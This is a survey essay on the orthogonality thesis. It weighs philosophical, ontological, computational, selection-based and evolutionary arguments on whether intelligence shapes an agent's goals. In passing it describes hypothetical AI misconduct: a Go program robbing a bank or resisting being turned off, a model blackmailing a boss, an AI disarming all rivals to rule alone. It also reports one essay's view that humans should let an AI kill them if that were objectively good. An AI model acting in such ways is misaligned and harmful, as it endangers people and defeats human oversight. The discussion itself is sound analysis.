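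The example is weaker than it looks because many of the scientists on Aaronson's list were Jewish and had strong reasons to oppose Hitler, regardless of how intelligence affected their ethics. Education could also improve people's behaviour without giving them new final goals. Someone who reads about conditions on slave ships is appalled because he already dislikes suffering, but a machine without that dislike might learn only historical facts from the same account. One commenter on the essay had not realised that academics thought college made students more ethical, and suggested testing the idea.

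Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, distinguish three ways in which intelligence might make an agent kinder. Kindness might serve the agent's other goals, the agent might have a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that each is either insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent AI unless its designers deliberately provide for it. As an example of the first, a shopkeeper who cares only about money may treat customers well so that they come back, but might treat them differently if he no longer needed their business.

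Aaronson defends comparing machines with humans by pointing out that ChatGPT, like humans, has no single overriding goal, and that future AIs might have several partial or changeable goals. He thinks that if one of these were the pursuit of wisdom, it would rule out killing people for the iron in their blood. This is a claim about which systems people are likely to build, so it could be true even if the orthogonality thesis is true.

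### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how people use the orthogonality thesis to argue that AI could wipe out humanity. The usual argument combines the thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon think both claims are true if "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence like a person's, which includes the ability to ask whether its task is the right one. They argue that the orthogonality thesis is credible only for instrumental intelligence, Bostrom's narrow sense of the word.

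They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier may be very good at carrying out orders, but he doesn't decide what they should be. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose one battle to win the war. In the same way, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

Müller and Cannon then imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. To be dangerous, it would have to realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that it cannot win if someone turns it off. They see no principled reason why a system that can think of those things could never think that winning by better play is more honourable, or that some things matter more than winning at Go.

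Defenders of the thesis don't need to draw that distinction. As Dung argues, the machine could have all these thoughts and still have no motive to change its goal. It could write a good essay on fair play, consider giving up Go for something more important, and predict that it would then win fewer games. If so, one kind of intelligence, broad enough to cover both bank robbery and moral philosophy, would be enough for both claims. Müller and Cannon consider the possibility of moral insight without moral motivation. They reply that it would need its own defence, and that a machine without moral motivation might have no motivation at all. But a machine that robs a bank to win at Go clearly has some motivation.

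A better argument for this view is that humans reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This leaves out most of what people live for, such as their children and their religion. Dung also argues that machines may differ from us because training may fix an AI's goals through a process unrelated to its reasoning. That is plausible for a game-playing system, but someone would have to show it separately for each new kind of AI.

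Müller and Cannon conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for expecting superintelligent AI to cause human extinction. They still think a machine with great instrumental intelligence could do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Learning what to want

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, uses the name "Hume's dilemma" for a puzzle about a machine that changes its final goal after reflection. If the machine changed the goal to meet some standard, then meeting that standard seems to have been its final goal all along. If it had no standard, the change was arbitrary and it learned nothing.

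Petersen's argument starts from the vagueness of most goals. A machine told to make as many paperclips as possible would need to know whether staples count, or C-clamps, or clips 20 nanometres long, and whether something is still a paperclip when there is no paper left and nobody to use it. No programmer could settle every such question beforehand, so the machine would have to work out for itself what its goal was. Petersen proposes that it could do this by adjusting its beliefs and possible goals until they supported one another. This search for coherence can rule out a goal that both requires and forbids tiny paperclips, but coherence is too formal to be a final goal itself. He thinks humans do something similar. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, we can say that he has a new final goal or that he has found a better way to be happy, and there may be no sharp line between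 the two.

Petersen then argues that a coherent agent must cooperate with its own future selves. His example is Hortense, Sharon Street's version of Parfit's man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday, but she may have to hire thugs to carry her there, because her Tuesday self will resist and will know every detail of the plan. A machine that wanted to avoid such conflicts would try to keep its goals consistent over time. But software can copy and rewrite itself, so there would be no clear boundary between its future self and a descendant with the same purpose.

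Petersen then argues that if the machine's descendants carry on its purpose, the machine likewise carries on the purpose of the people who made it, who presumably wanted paperclips that someone could use. Those people inherited aims from others, and their aims overlap with everyone else's. The machine would end up trying to make its goals cohere with those of all creatures, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

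The hardest step to accept is the one from a machine's own goals back to its makers' purposes. A woman may know that her parents had her so that someone would inherit the farm, understand why they wanted an heir, and still become a violinist. A machine could likewise understand its makers' purposes without adopting them, especially if it already had a purpose of its own. It could also reach coherence by ignoring other people's goals instead of reconciling them with its own.

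Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be highly ethical at about 30 per cent. His argument has six main steps, and an 82 per cent chance of each being right, given the ones before it, would produce that figure (0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30). He also allows an exception for simple goals. If someone could specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy, shape and size, the machine might have nothing left to learn about its goal, and "we would still be in serious trouble". Language models do not start with such an exact goal, but Petersen's argument also requires a system to reason about what its goals should be, which is different from having them shaped by training.

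### Ends that come with being an agent

Petersen's machine becomes ethical partly because of what it believes about its makers and successors. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), tried to derive morality from agency alone. An agent that can reflect on its desires must decide which to act on. Korsgaard argued that in deciding, it treats its own power of choice as a source of value and so must, to be consistent, value the same power in others. If she is right, and if intelligence requires being a coherent agent, every superintelligence would be ethical.

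Petersen finds this argument too quick and cites a reply by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard imagined a version of Caligula, a Roman emperor with a reputation for cruelty, who is perfectly coherent and aims to cause as much suffering as possible. This Caligula can value his own power of choice, plan carefully and never contradict himself. To show that he is making an error, Korsgaard needs the step from valuing one's own choices to valuing other people's, which Caligula would reject.

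The philosopher David Enoch objected to the whole strategy. He asked why, even if nothing counts as an agent unless it has certain ends, anyone should care about being an agent rather than a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks those ends. Defenders of the strategy reply that asking for reasons is already something agents do, so nobody can ask from outside agency whether to be an agent. Enoch answered that being unable to leave a game doesn't by itself give a player a reason to care about winning it.

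For machines, the question is partly one of engineering. If someone could build a shmagent that predicted and planned as well as any agent, it could fill the world with paperclips even if philosophers didn't count it as an agent. Korsgaard's view would limit what intelligent machines could want only if a shmagent had to be worse at something, which brings us back to Dung's test.

Street goes further than Enoch and defends what she calls "ideally coherent eccentrics". These are imaginary agents with bizarre final goals who have all their facts right, are consistent, and would keep their goals however long they reflected. One of them is the man who bears his Tuesday pain calmly. Petersen agrees that this man is coherent but suggests he is less eccentric than he looks, because he always avoids the distress that pain normally causes.

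If every eccentric turned out, on closer inspection, to want something ordinary, then coherent agents might be capable of few strange goals. The coherent Caligula is a problem for this suggestion because his goal is easy to understand and remains monstrous however much detail we add.

Street's defence fits her wider view of value. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she describes a theory on which an agent has a reason to do something if it would still think so after reflection had brought its values into balance. On this theory, an agent can be wrong about its reasons, so someone who wants revenge may have no reason to take it if they would drop the desire after thinking it through. But an agent that would still want to count sand after such reflection has a reason to count sand. Reflection would make each agent's goals consistent without bringing different agents'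 goals closer together.

### Evolution and moral truth

Street's 2006 paper also gives reason to doubt that a superintelligence would discover moral truths and then treat humans well. She begins with values shared across many cultures: that we have reason to stay alive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should repay those who help us. Creatures with the opposite values would have walked off cliffs and attacked their young. Street infers that natural selection has had an enormous influence on human values, though culture and rational reflection have also shaped them.

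A realist then has to explain how evolution's influence on our values relates to moral truths that hold whatever anyone values. If the two are unrelated, evolution could have pushed us towards the truth only by a remarkable coincidence, and most of our values are probably mistaken. If they are related, the realist has to say that our ancestors survived better because they could detect moral truths. Street thinks this is bad science. Parents who care for their children leave more descendants whether or not there is a moral truth about it, so the truth adds nothing to the explanation. She concludes that we should give up realism.

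Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate it with an example. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true (one species of baobab grows wild there), but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

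Realists have several replies. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts is less implausible than most people assume. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a particular claim about value is true and the other side if it is false, so evolution gives them no new reason for doubt either way. The essay on the orthogonality thesis replies that evolution also gave us a general ability to reason, which we could use to correct our evolved values.

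If that last reply is right, a superintelligence might correct its values in the same way and largely agree with thoughtful humans. But if realism is true, and Street is right that it leaves most of our values mistaken, a machine that found the moral truth and acted on it might disagree with us about almost everything. It might see no special reason to prefer human lives, or any lives at all. The essay accepts this possibility, and holds that if it were objectively good for an AI to kill us, we should let it. Dung says something similar in a footnote. So even if all three premises of the realist argument are true, they show only that a superintelligence would be good, which may not mean it would be good for us.

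A debunking argument might also change an AI's values even if the argument is unsound, as Dale and Saad point out. Developers might train an AI to accept a narrow one, such as an argument against favouring our own species, and the AI might go on to reject other attachments with similar origins, including people's special concern for friends and family. An AI could also apply the same reasoning to its own values, since they come from humans who are often irrational and who deliberately shaped them. If developers tried to keep such arguments from an AI, it might notice the omission and conclude that they had something to hide.

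Dale and Saad recommend erring towards systems that change their values too little in response to these arguments, because a wrong response could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while a correct one would not be enough to make a dangerous AI safe. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. To test such a parliament, researchers might give its members invented evidence that evolution alone explains why people think early death is bad, then ask them to vote on killing a human in return for a slightly larger budget. The human would be fictitious, but the members would not know this. The design depends on inaction being the safer mistake, and Dale and Saad acknowledge that it isn't always, for example when an AI is driving on a motorway.

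## The view that goals change as intelligence grows

An agent's goals might change as it becomes more intelligent even if there are no moral truths for it to discover. Several writers accept that a brilliant paperclip-maker could exist, and that a superintelligence might care nothing for people, but deny that intelligence and goals vary independently in systems that learn and compete. Some think an agent's goals depend on its picture of the world, so learning changes both. Others argue that a system able to take on any goal would need too many resources, that a mind with a single goal could not cope with a complicated world, or that competition favours agents that want to become more intelligent.

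### Goals that depend on a picture of the world

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, thinks that greater intelligence changes an agent's goals without giving all agents the same ones. She calls this the obliqueness thesis. Her reason is that minds do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay as they were. She therefore rejects both Bostrom's picture, in which intelligence and final goals are axes at right angles, and the opposite extreme, a diagonal on which all agents' final goals converge as their intelligence grows. Her very rough guess is that the true line lies three degrees from the diagonal, though she admits it is unclear what that angle measures, and one reader suggested sixty degrees instead.

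She argues in part that simple agents cannot have fully consistent preferences, because working them out takes too much computation, while capable agents have a reason to remove inconsistencies that others could exploit. Her most concrete argument concerns ontology, the set of basic things and properties an agent uses to describe the world. A goal has to be about something in the agent's ontology, and learning can replace that ontology.

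Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives the example of a programmer who knows about atoms but not nuclei and builds a machine to make as much diamond as possible. In the machine's model of the world, atoms are basic objects, and a carbon atom is an object of type 6. Each carbon atom in diamond is bonded to four others, so the utility function counts type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. The machine then gets experimental results that only nuclear physics explains well. Nuclear physics has protons and neutrons but no basic objects of type 6, so the function has nothing to count.

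The result depends on the machine's design. If the machine can consider only universes made of basic atoms, its best explanation will be that it is inside a simulation running on an enormous computer made of basic atoms. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation, but how it would act is hard to predict. A more sensible machine would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and would go on making diamonds. The entry describes finding a general rule for this kind of revision as an open problem.

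Even a sensible machine has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon if its programmer wrote its goal for a model of the world that had no neutrons. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines carbon as any nucleus with six protons, which includes carbon-14, but a definition that also required six neutrons would exclude it. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, because people learned to care about whole human minds before they found out that minds have parts, some of which chimpanzees share.

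De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to translate goals automatically. His method looks for a map φ from the new ontology to the old one. For each state *j* of the new model, φ(*i* | *j*) is the probability that it corresponds to state *i* of the old model. If U is the old utility function, the new one is

U′(*j*) = Σ φ(*i* | *j*) × U(*i*), summed over the old states *i*.

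A program finds φ together with a second map in the opposite direction. It adjusts both maps until each model can replace the other as well as possible in predicting the effects of actions and what the agent will see.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle place about evenly between the old second and third. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, so the agent still goes to the right end.

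That goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. If it had wanted to stand in the second of the four places, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the second of the five places and 0.503 to the middle one. An agent that used to care about only one place would now value the next one about half as much.

De Blanc himself called the method ad hoc, and it would need too much computation for a large model. Taylor's more basic objection is that new theories in physics rarely just add detail to old ones, so any map between them has to distort something. She thinks choosing which distortions to minimise is more like having a preference than following a rule of rationality. If so, an agent's intelligence affects its goals through its ontology, and strong orthogonality is false.

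However, some concepts may survive a change of theory. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved a condition under which they must. For example, if a gas has settled to an even temperature, you can work out that temperature from either of two distant parts alone. Once you know it, the exact state of the molecules in one part gives you no more information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a concept with both properties a natural latent. If another agent has quite different concepts, but makes the same predictions about the two parts and can fully account for the connection between them, its concepts must contain the temperature in some form, because the temperature is all that connects the parts.

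They also proved the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. The other agent's concept might be a complete description of either part of the gas, so a concept that is sure to be recoverable must be recoverable from each part alone. Both results hold approximately when the conditions do.

In another of de Blanc's examples, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature. It understands temperature as the movement of atoms, and then it learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic. If temperature is a natural latent, the agent can find its goal again in the new theory. It is less clear whether "diamond" or "paperclip" is a natural latent. The theorem also assumes that both models make the same predictions about the observations in question, so it helps only where the old theory was accurate. And it doesn't determine whether carbon-14 should count, because the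 old concept didn't distinguish between isotopes of carbon.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) suggests defining the goal from the start with a specification, which the agent matches to objects in whatever model of the world it learns. An agent built to make diamonds might be given a description of how diamonds look and behave, and count whatever fits it as a diamond. This avoids tying the goal to one theory of matter, but the specification still relies on assumptions about the world that could turn out to be false.

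Even if an agent's goal changes, people might hardly notice. A machine that decided to exclude carbon-14 from its definition of diamond would still try to turn the world into diamond. Kinder goals would also be difficult to define in terms of particles, and probably more so, since friendship is much harder to define that way than diamond. Taylor's argument gives good reason to doubt that a very capable agent would want exactly what it wanted at the start, but little reason to expect strange goals to become familiar ones, and Taylor does not claim that they would.

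### The cost of being able to want anything

People often imagine an AI agent as having a model that predicts the results of each action, a reward function that scores them and a planner that picks the best action. Its goal could then be changed without altering the rest, just as a satnav can use the same map and route-finding method for any destination. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* that machine learning often produces something more like a commuter who has driven to the same office for ten years and no longer plans the route. Habits learned for one goal don't help the agent pursue a different one.

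Habits take little computation to use. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge describes systems that learn from many solved examples to go straight from a problem to an answer, instead of working out each answer afresh. Suppose planning takes 1,000 units of computation per decision, while a trained system takes a million units to train and 1 unit per decision. The trained system uses less computation overall after about 1,001 decisions. But if the goal changes every hundred decisions, and each change requires new training, planning uses less.

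A system trained for one reward may therefore do badly if someone swaps in another. Some systems learn only the facts that helped them earn their reward, rather than a general model of the world. A cleaning robot trained this way might register dirt and furniture but nothing about the paintings on the walls, so nobody could simply tell it to start looking after the paintings. To keep every goal available, a system would have to store a lot of information that is useless for its present goal. Millidge expects real systems to fall somewhere between the pure specialist and the fully flexible planner.

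Millidge distinguishes two claims. Orthogonality "in design" means that someone could build a capable AI for any goal, while orthogonality "at runtime" means that one AI could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. His argument concerns only switching. Several readers replied that the orthogonality thesis was always about design, and they are right that his argument does not count against that version. An AI specialized in making paperclips need not require more resources than one specialized in anything else. If Millidge is right, such an AI would also be harder to convert to a better goal afterwards.

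Language models are more flexible than the specialized systems Millidge describes. One commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* observed that models with very broad training can pursue any goal a human might plausibly have. The same model will plan a wedding or correct a computer program, depending on what the user types. Developers pay for this flexibility because customers want many different things done. But these are tasks, and it might still be hard to give a new final goal to a model that readily accepts new tasks.

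### Whether one goal can guide a mind through a complicated world

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen thinks that a machine with one overriding goal could not be very intelligent. To act well, an agent has to pick out the few facts and options that matter from a practically endless number, a difficulty known as the frame problem. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) illustrates this with chess. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.

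Outside games and texts, there is no limit to the things that might get in a system's way. Heylighen asks how a paperclip-making system could list them all, including every living person, rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds. If it replaced wood with metal to keep out termites, it would have more problems with rust.

Animals avoid the problem because evolution has given them many separate values, which direct their attention. An animal spits out a bitter berry without calculating how eating it would affect its chances of survival, and fear can take over when it hears a twig crack. These values often conflict, which Heylighen regards as an advantage, since each keeps the others from going to extremes. In his view, a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have nothing to narrow its attention and would be overwhelmed by the possibilities.

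His numbers show that no agent can find the best plan by checking every plan, but an agent with one goal can still find good ones. A chess program that considers three promising moves at each of ten turns looks at 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences, instead of 30¹⁰, which is about 590 trillion. It needs some sense of relevance to pick those moves, but it can learn this from the positions that tend to lead to wins. Programs of this general kind play far better than any human, and their only goal is to win. They may treat control of the centre as important, but only as a means to winning.

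Heylighen accepts that rules of thumb can cut down a search, but says they tend to work only for one type of problem. The main general method he allows is hill-climbing, in which a system repeatedly takes whichever step seems to improve its position most. He points out that the system then needs values to judge each small step in its context, but these values can be instrumental. A paperclip-maker could learn to notice rust because rust tends to reduce the number of paperclips. Heylighen doesn't show that these values must be final goals, which he would need to do to rule out single-minded machines.

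Present AI systems provide some evidence against Heylighen's view. There are far too many possible proofs to check them all, just as there are too many possible chess games, yet AI systems now prove conjectures that had been open for decades, when the only requirement is that every step be valid. Heylighen calls the recent results in mathematics impressive, but he regards mathematics as a closed world and cites early evidence that AI agents do much worse than people on open-ended research questions. Agents built from language models can handle less orderly tasks, but they learned what is relevant from human writing, so their performance doesn't show how a machine without that source would manage.

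Heylighen's own examples of language models count against his view that a sense of relevance has to come with good intentions. He warns that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the boss, and that developers have to train models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. This training would be unnecessary if a model could tell what was relevant only when the purpose was decent.

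### Competition between goals

The British philosopher Nick Land thinks competition pushes goals in a particular direction. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes Land's essay "Against Orthogonality", which rejects the idea that values are "transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that they come to it from outside. Land and his opponents agree that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones, such as staying in existence and gaining resources. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro called these "basic AI drives". Land thinks they are what intelligent agents ultimately come to want, and that the most important is the drive to become more intelligent.

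A pseudonymous essay of April 2026, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, develops this view. It grants that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it, but denies that an agent that keeps improving itself would hold on to a simple goal it happened to acquire in training. A paperclip-maker would have to keep translating "paperclip" into each new model of the world and resist changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, while competing with rivals that wanted general capability and didn't have to do either. The essay also argues that means turn into ends as minds develop. The urge that led our ancestors to explore the next valley now leads their descendants to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe.

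Even a slight burden matters if the competition goes on for long enough. Suppose two lineages of agents start with equal resources, and one has a growth factor 1 per cent larger than the other's in each period. After *t* periods, the faster lineage has 1.01ᵗ times the resources of the slower one. After 1,000 periods, it has about 21,000 times as much, and the slower lineage has less than 0.005 per cent of their combined resources. Even if the slower lineage had started with a thousand times as much, it would have fallen behind after 695 periods.

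A strange goal may not slow its holder's growth at all, though this argument assumes a loss of 1 per cent in every period. A paperclip-maker that expects to make more paperclips by waiting can put everything into factories, research and defence, just as a rival that loves intelligence would, and the two will grow at the same rate. The paperclip-maker loses ground only when it starts spending resources on paperclips. Competition therefore favours agents that save their resources, whatever they plan to spend them on later. If the paperclip-maker turned 1 per cent of its resources into paperclips in every period, then after 1,000 periods it would have about one 23,000th of what it could have had.

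The burden of translation matters much more if it keeps recurring. An agent that loses 5 per cent of its resources once, while working out what a paperclip is in quantum physics, will be 5 per cent smaller from then on. If it lost 5 per cent in every period, it would soon be negligible. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth. The rival that loves intelligence would also have some translating to do, because it has to decide what counts as intelligence when its concepts change.

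Some goals can't be postponed, though. An agent that cares about the people now alive cannot neglect them for a thousand periods and help them afterwards, and one that wants to leave forests standing cannot use the land they occupy. In a ruthless competition, these goals would put an agent at a greater disadvantage than the goal of making paperclips. If the selection argument works, then, selection would act more strongly against kind machines than against paperclip-makers.

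*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that a plan to seek resources "for now" doesn't settle which motives will survive reflection, changes of ontology and surprises. This may be partly right, since an agent that loves learning might explore things whose usefulness nobody could have foreseen. But a paperclip-maker could explore too, just as the cube-maker could study electromagnetism. The essay also doubts that a machine clever enough to defeat its rivals could fail to notice that its goal was an accident of training. But the machine might notice and not mind, in the way that people go on loving their children after learning that natural selection gave them that love.

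One commenter doubted that competition favours intelligence at all, arguing that ants are enormously successful because they suit their surroundings so well. Simple software agents that could copy themselves using almost no resources, and take useful tricks from competitors, might defeat much cleverer ones by being fast, numerous and varied. The essay's author replied that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That may be true of ants, but the calculation rewards growth, so it favours intelligence only where intelligence is the best way to grow.

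The essay lists four findings that would count against it: increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes of ontology, self-modifying systems protect the goals they inherited, reflection does not unsettle narrow goals in people or machines, or agents with rigid targets routinely beat agents that pursue intelligence when they compete in complex environments. Researchers could run small versions of the last test now. A fair test would have to include an agent that has a narrow target but builds up resources before pursuing it, since an agent that made paperclips from the first day would probably lose whether or not the essay is right.

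The last item on the list is a single agent that ends the competition before selection has had time to take effect. After 100 periods, the faster lineage in the calculation has grown only 2.7 times as much as the slower one, so a slower lineage that started with three times the resources would still be ahead. If it could then permanently disarm all the others, its slower growth over the next 900 periods would not matter.

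*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats this as the strongest objection and answers that a sole ruler would still need intelligence to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its descendants. In discussion of the essay, its author added that Rome and the British Empire dominated their worlds without escaping selection. But both had rivals, and no emperor could copy his own motives exactly into his successor. A ruler that needs intelligence to stay in power also need not want it for its own sake. The greater danger to its goal might come from its own copies. If it sent them to distant stars and their goals drifted apart, they could begin to compete, and selection would start again.

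## The view that human motives are products of one evolutionary history

Competition among self-improving machines is still hypothetical, but living things have competed for about four billion years. Humans are the best-studied intelligent agents whose final goals came from such competition. Street used this history to argue against moral realism, but it also bears on how widely goals can vary. If human motives depend on accidents of our ancestry, minds with a different origin will probably want different things, but machines might come to share our motives if any intelligent creature would need them.

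### Why organisms want proxies

Suppose some of our distant ancestors enjoyed sweet fruit slightly more than others did, and their children tended to inherit the taste. Sweet fruit was ripe and full of sugar, so those who looked for it were better fed and raised slightly more children. After enough generations, almost everyone liked sweet things, though people had looked for fruit because they enjoyed it, not because they were trying to have more descendants.

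Natural selection favours what biologists call "inclusive genetic fitness", which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, either through its own offspring or by helping relatives who carry the same genes. Sweetness, sex and status are proxies for fitness because getting them usually went along with reproductive success in the places where our ancestors lived.

A proxy can fail when circumstances change. People like the artificial sweetener sucralose, which is several hundred times as sweet as sugar, even though it provides almost no energy. Contraception is a clearer case. Selection favoured a desire for sex because sex led to children, and contraception lets people satisfy that desire without having any. Its users understand how reproduction works and choose contraception because it prevents pregnancy.

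The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe organisms as executors of adaptations rather than maximizers of fitness. An adaptation is a feature that natural selection built up because it solved a recurring problem. An essay on the website Read the Sequences applies their idea to taste buds, which suited a world where people lived near starvation and ate apples and roast rabbit, but now operate amid cheap chocolate and constant advertising.

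In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), Tooby and Cosmides argued against biologists who explained behaviour by its present contribution to reproduction. One of them, Robin Dunbar, had suggested that the varied social strategies within a species might all follow from a single rule, such as maximizing the number of offspring that reach maturity. Tooby and Cosmides replied that present conditions cannot explain how an organism is built, because it received its genes before it met those conditions. If people's behaviour still helps them reproduce, this is either a coincidence or a result of the modern world still resembling the ancestral one in the relevant ways. They thought the mistake came partly from a human fondness for explaining things by purposes, which leads even physicists to talk informally about what a muon "wants" to do. This fondness makes it easy to move from the metaphor that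 reproduction is evolution's goal to the false claim that it is the organism's goal.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* lists "untestability and story telling" among the standard objections to the field. This is a reasonable worry about specific claims, such as an account of why people enjoy music, because nobody can observe how the taste evolved. The objection is much weaker against the general claim that evolution gave people desires that served as proxies for reproduction. A creature that wanted only to spread its genes might use contraception to space out its children, but it would not stop at two, as many people do, when it could raise ten.

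In principle, selection could have produced creatures that wanted only to reproduce. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) describes such creatures. They would eat because they knew that starving creatures have no children, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets reduced their chances of reproducing. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she became a net burden, and would then kill herself.

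Yudkowsky gives two reasons why humans evolved many desires, which he calls "a thousand shards of desire", instead of a single desire to maximize reproductive fitness. First, early humans had no concept of fitness. The theory of natural selection is less than two centuries old, and biologists worked out the main causes of reproductive success only in the last hundred years, so an early human who tried to maximize fitness would have done it very badly. Second, animals were learning from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. An animal that could not foresee the winter could still learn which prey tasted best. When our ancestors began to make long plans, they planned how to get the things they already enjoyed, which required a much smaller change to the brain than replacing all those desires with one.

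Heylighen adds that natural selection also corrects proxies. An animal with a taste for sweet things may eat a sweet but poisonous fruit. A lineage that keeps doing so will die out, so over time animals evolve further checks, such as disgust. But this takes many generations, and humans have not had time to evolve a check against the artificial sweetener sucralose, which has been on sale only since the 1990s.

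### Hive bees and peacocks

Charles Darwin considered how different the values of another intelligent species might be. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871), unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. (Worker bees do drive out or kill the males when the hive no longer needs them, and queens kill their rivals.)

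Darwin offered this as an extreme case, but his argument also implies a good deal of convergence. He thought any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was nearly as developed as ours. Hunger disappears after a meal and is hard to remember vividly, while the wish for company and approval is always there. An intelligent bee that had neglected the hive to feed itself would therefore regret it. Once bees had language, they could also tell one another what the hive expected, and habit would strengthen their obedience. They would have a sense of right and wrong, as we do, but would apply it to very different acts.

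The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that "a superior bee" would surely look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin doubted this, and answered in a later edition that many human societies had killed infant girls for the same purpose. To reach the milder solution, Sidgwick's bee would need some reluctance to kill as well as intelligence, because a clever bee that felt only a duty to kill might just find a quicker way to do it.

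Biologists can now explain part of the difference between bees and humans with a rule that applies to both. Selection favours helping a relative when

*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *b* is the benefit to the relative's reproduction, *c* is the cost to the helper's own, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For human brothers and sisters with the same parents, *r* is 1/2, so help that costs 1 has to bring a benefit of more than 2. Bees inherit their genes differently. A worker's *r* is 3/4 for a full sister and 1/4 for a brother, so help that costs 1 has to bring a sister only about 1.33, but has to bring a brother more than 4. The same rule therefore produces different family feelings in the two species.

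Other differences may be closer to pure accident. Darwin pointed out that many animals have some sense of beauty but "admire widely-different objects". A peacock's heavy, conspicuous tail does not help him find food or escape from tigers. The usual explanation is that peahens preferred males with impressive tails. The statistician Ronald Fisher showed how such a preference could sustain itself. Once most hens like long tails, a hen that chooses a long-tailed mate will have sons that most hens like, so the tail and the taste for it spread together. The process might equally have begun with a different ornament. Some biologists think the tail is a sign of health, which would make the preference less arbitrary, but many other burdensome displays could have been signs of health too.

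Bostrom emphasises what evolved species would have in common. He would not be very surprised if an intelligent alien had motives related to food, air, temperature, saving energy, injury, disease, predators, reproduction or protecting its young. If it came from a social species, it might also be loyal to its group, resent those who benefited without contributing, and perhaps care about its reputation. Every evolved creature faces some of these problems, so it is reasonable to expect motives that deal with them.

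Darwin's bees fit this list. The list covers the subjects that an alien's motives would probably concern, and bees that kill their brothers for the good of the hive have strong motives about family and group loyalty. Bostrom's prediction could therefore be correct even if we found the alien's values horrifying.

The best evidence for convergence would come from species that developed similar motives separately. Darwin collected some possible examples. An explorer found a blind old pelican on a salt lake in Utah, and it was very fat, so its companions had presumably been feeding it. Indian crows fed two or three blind members of their group. In Abyssinia, an old male baboon came back down a hillside to rescue a young one surrounded by dogs. The last common ancestor of birds and baboons lived more than 300 million years ago, so any sympathy in crows may have evolved separately from ours. But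 these are anecdotes about behaviour, and Darwin also reported that social animals sometimes drive out a wounded companion or gore it to death.

### What people in different cultures share

Anthropologists and psychologists have tested whether human values are the same everywhere. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, started from the mathematics of cooperation. In many situations, two individuals both do better by cooperating than by fighting or ignoring each other. For example, two animals that leave each other's nests alone avoid wasting energy and risking injury in fights. From such situations, Curry and his colleagues derived seven types of behaviour that they predicted people would consider good: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting prior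 possession.

They then searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgements about these seven behaviours. The records came from more than 600 sources, according to Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*. Every judgement they found was favourable. Most of the seven values appeared in most of the societies, and they were equally common in every region of the world.

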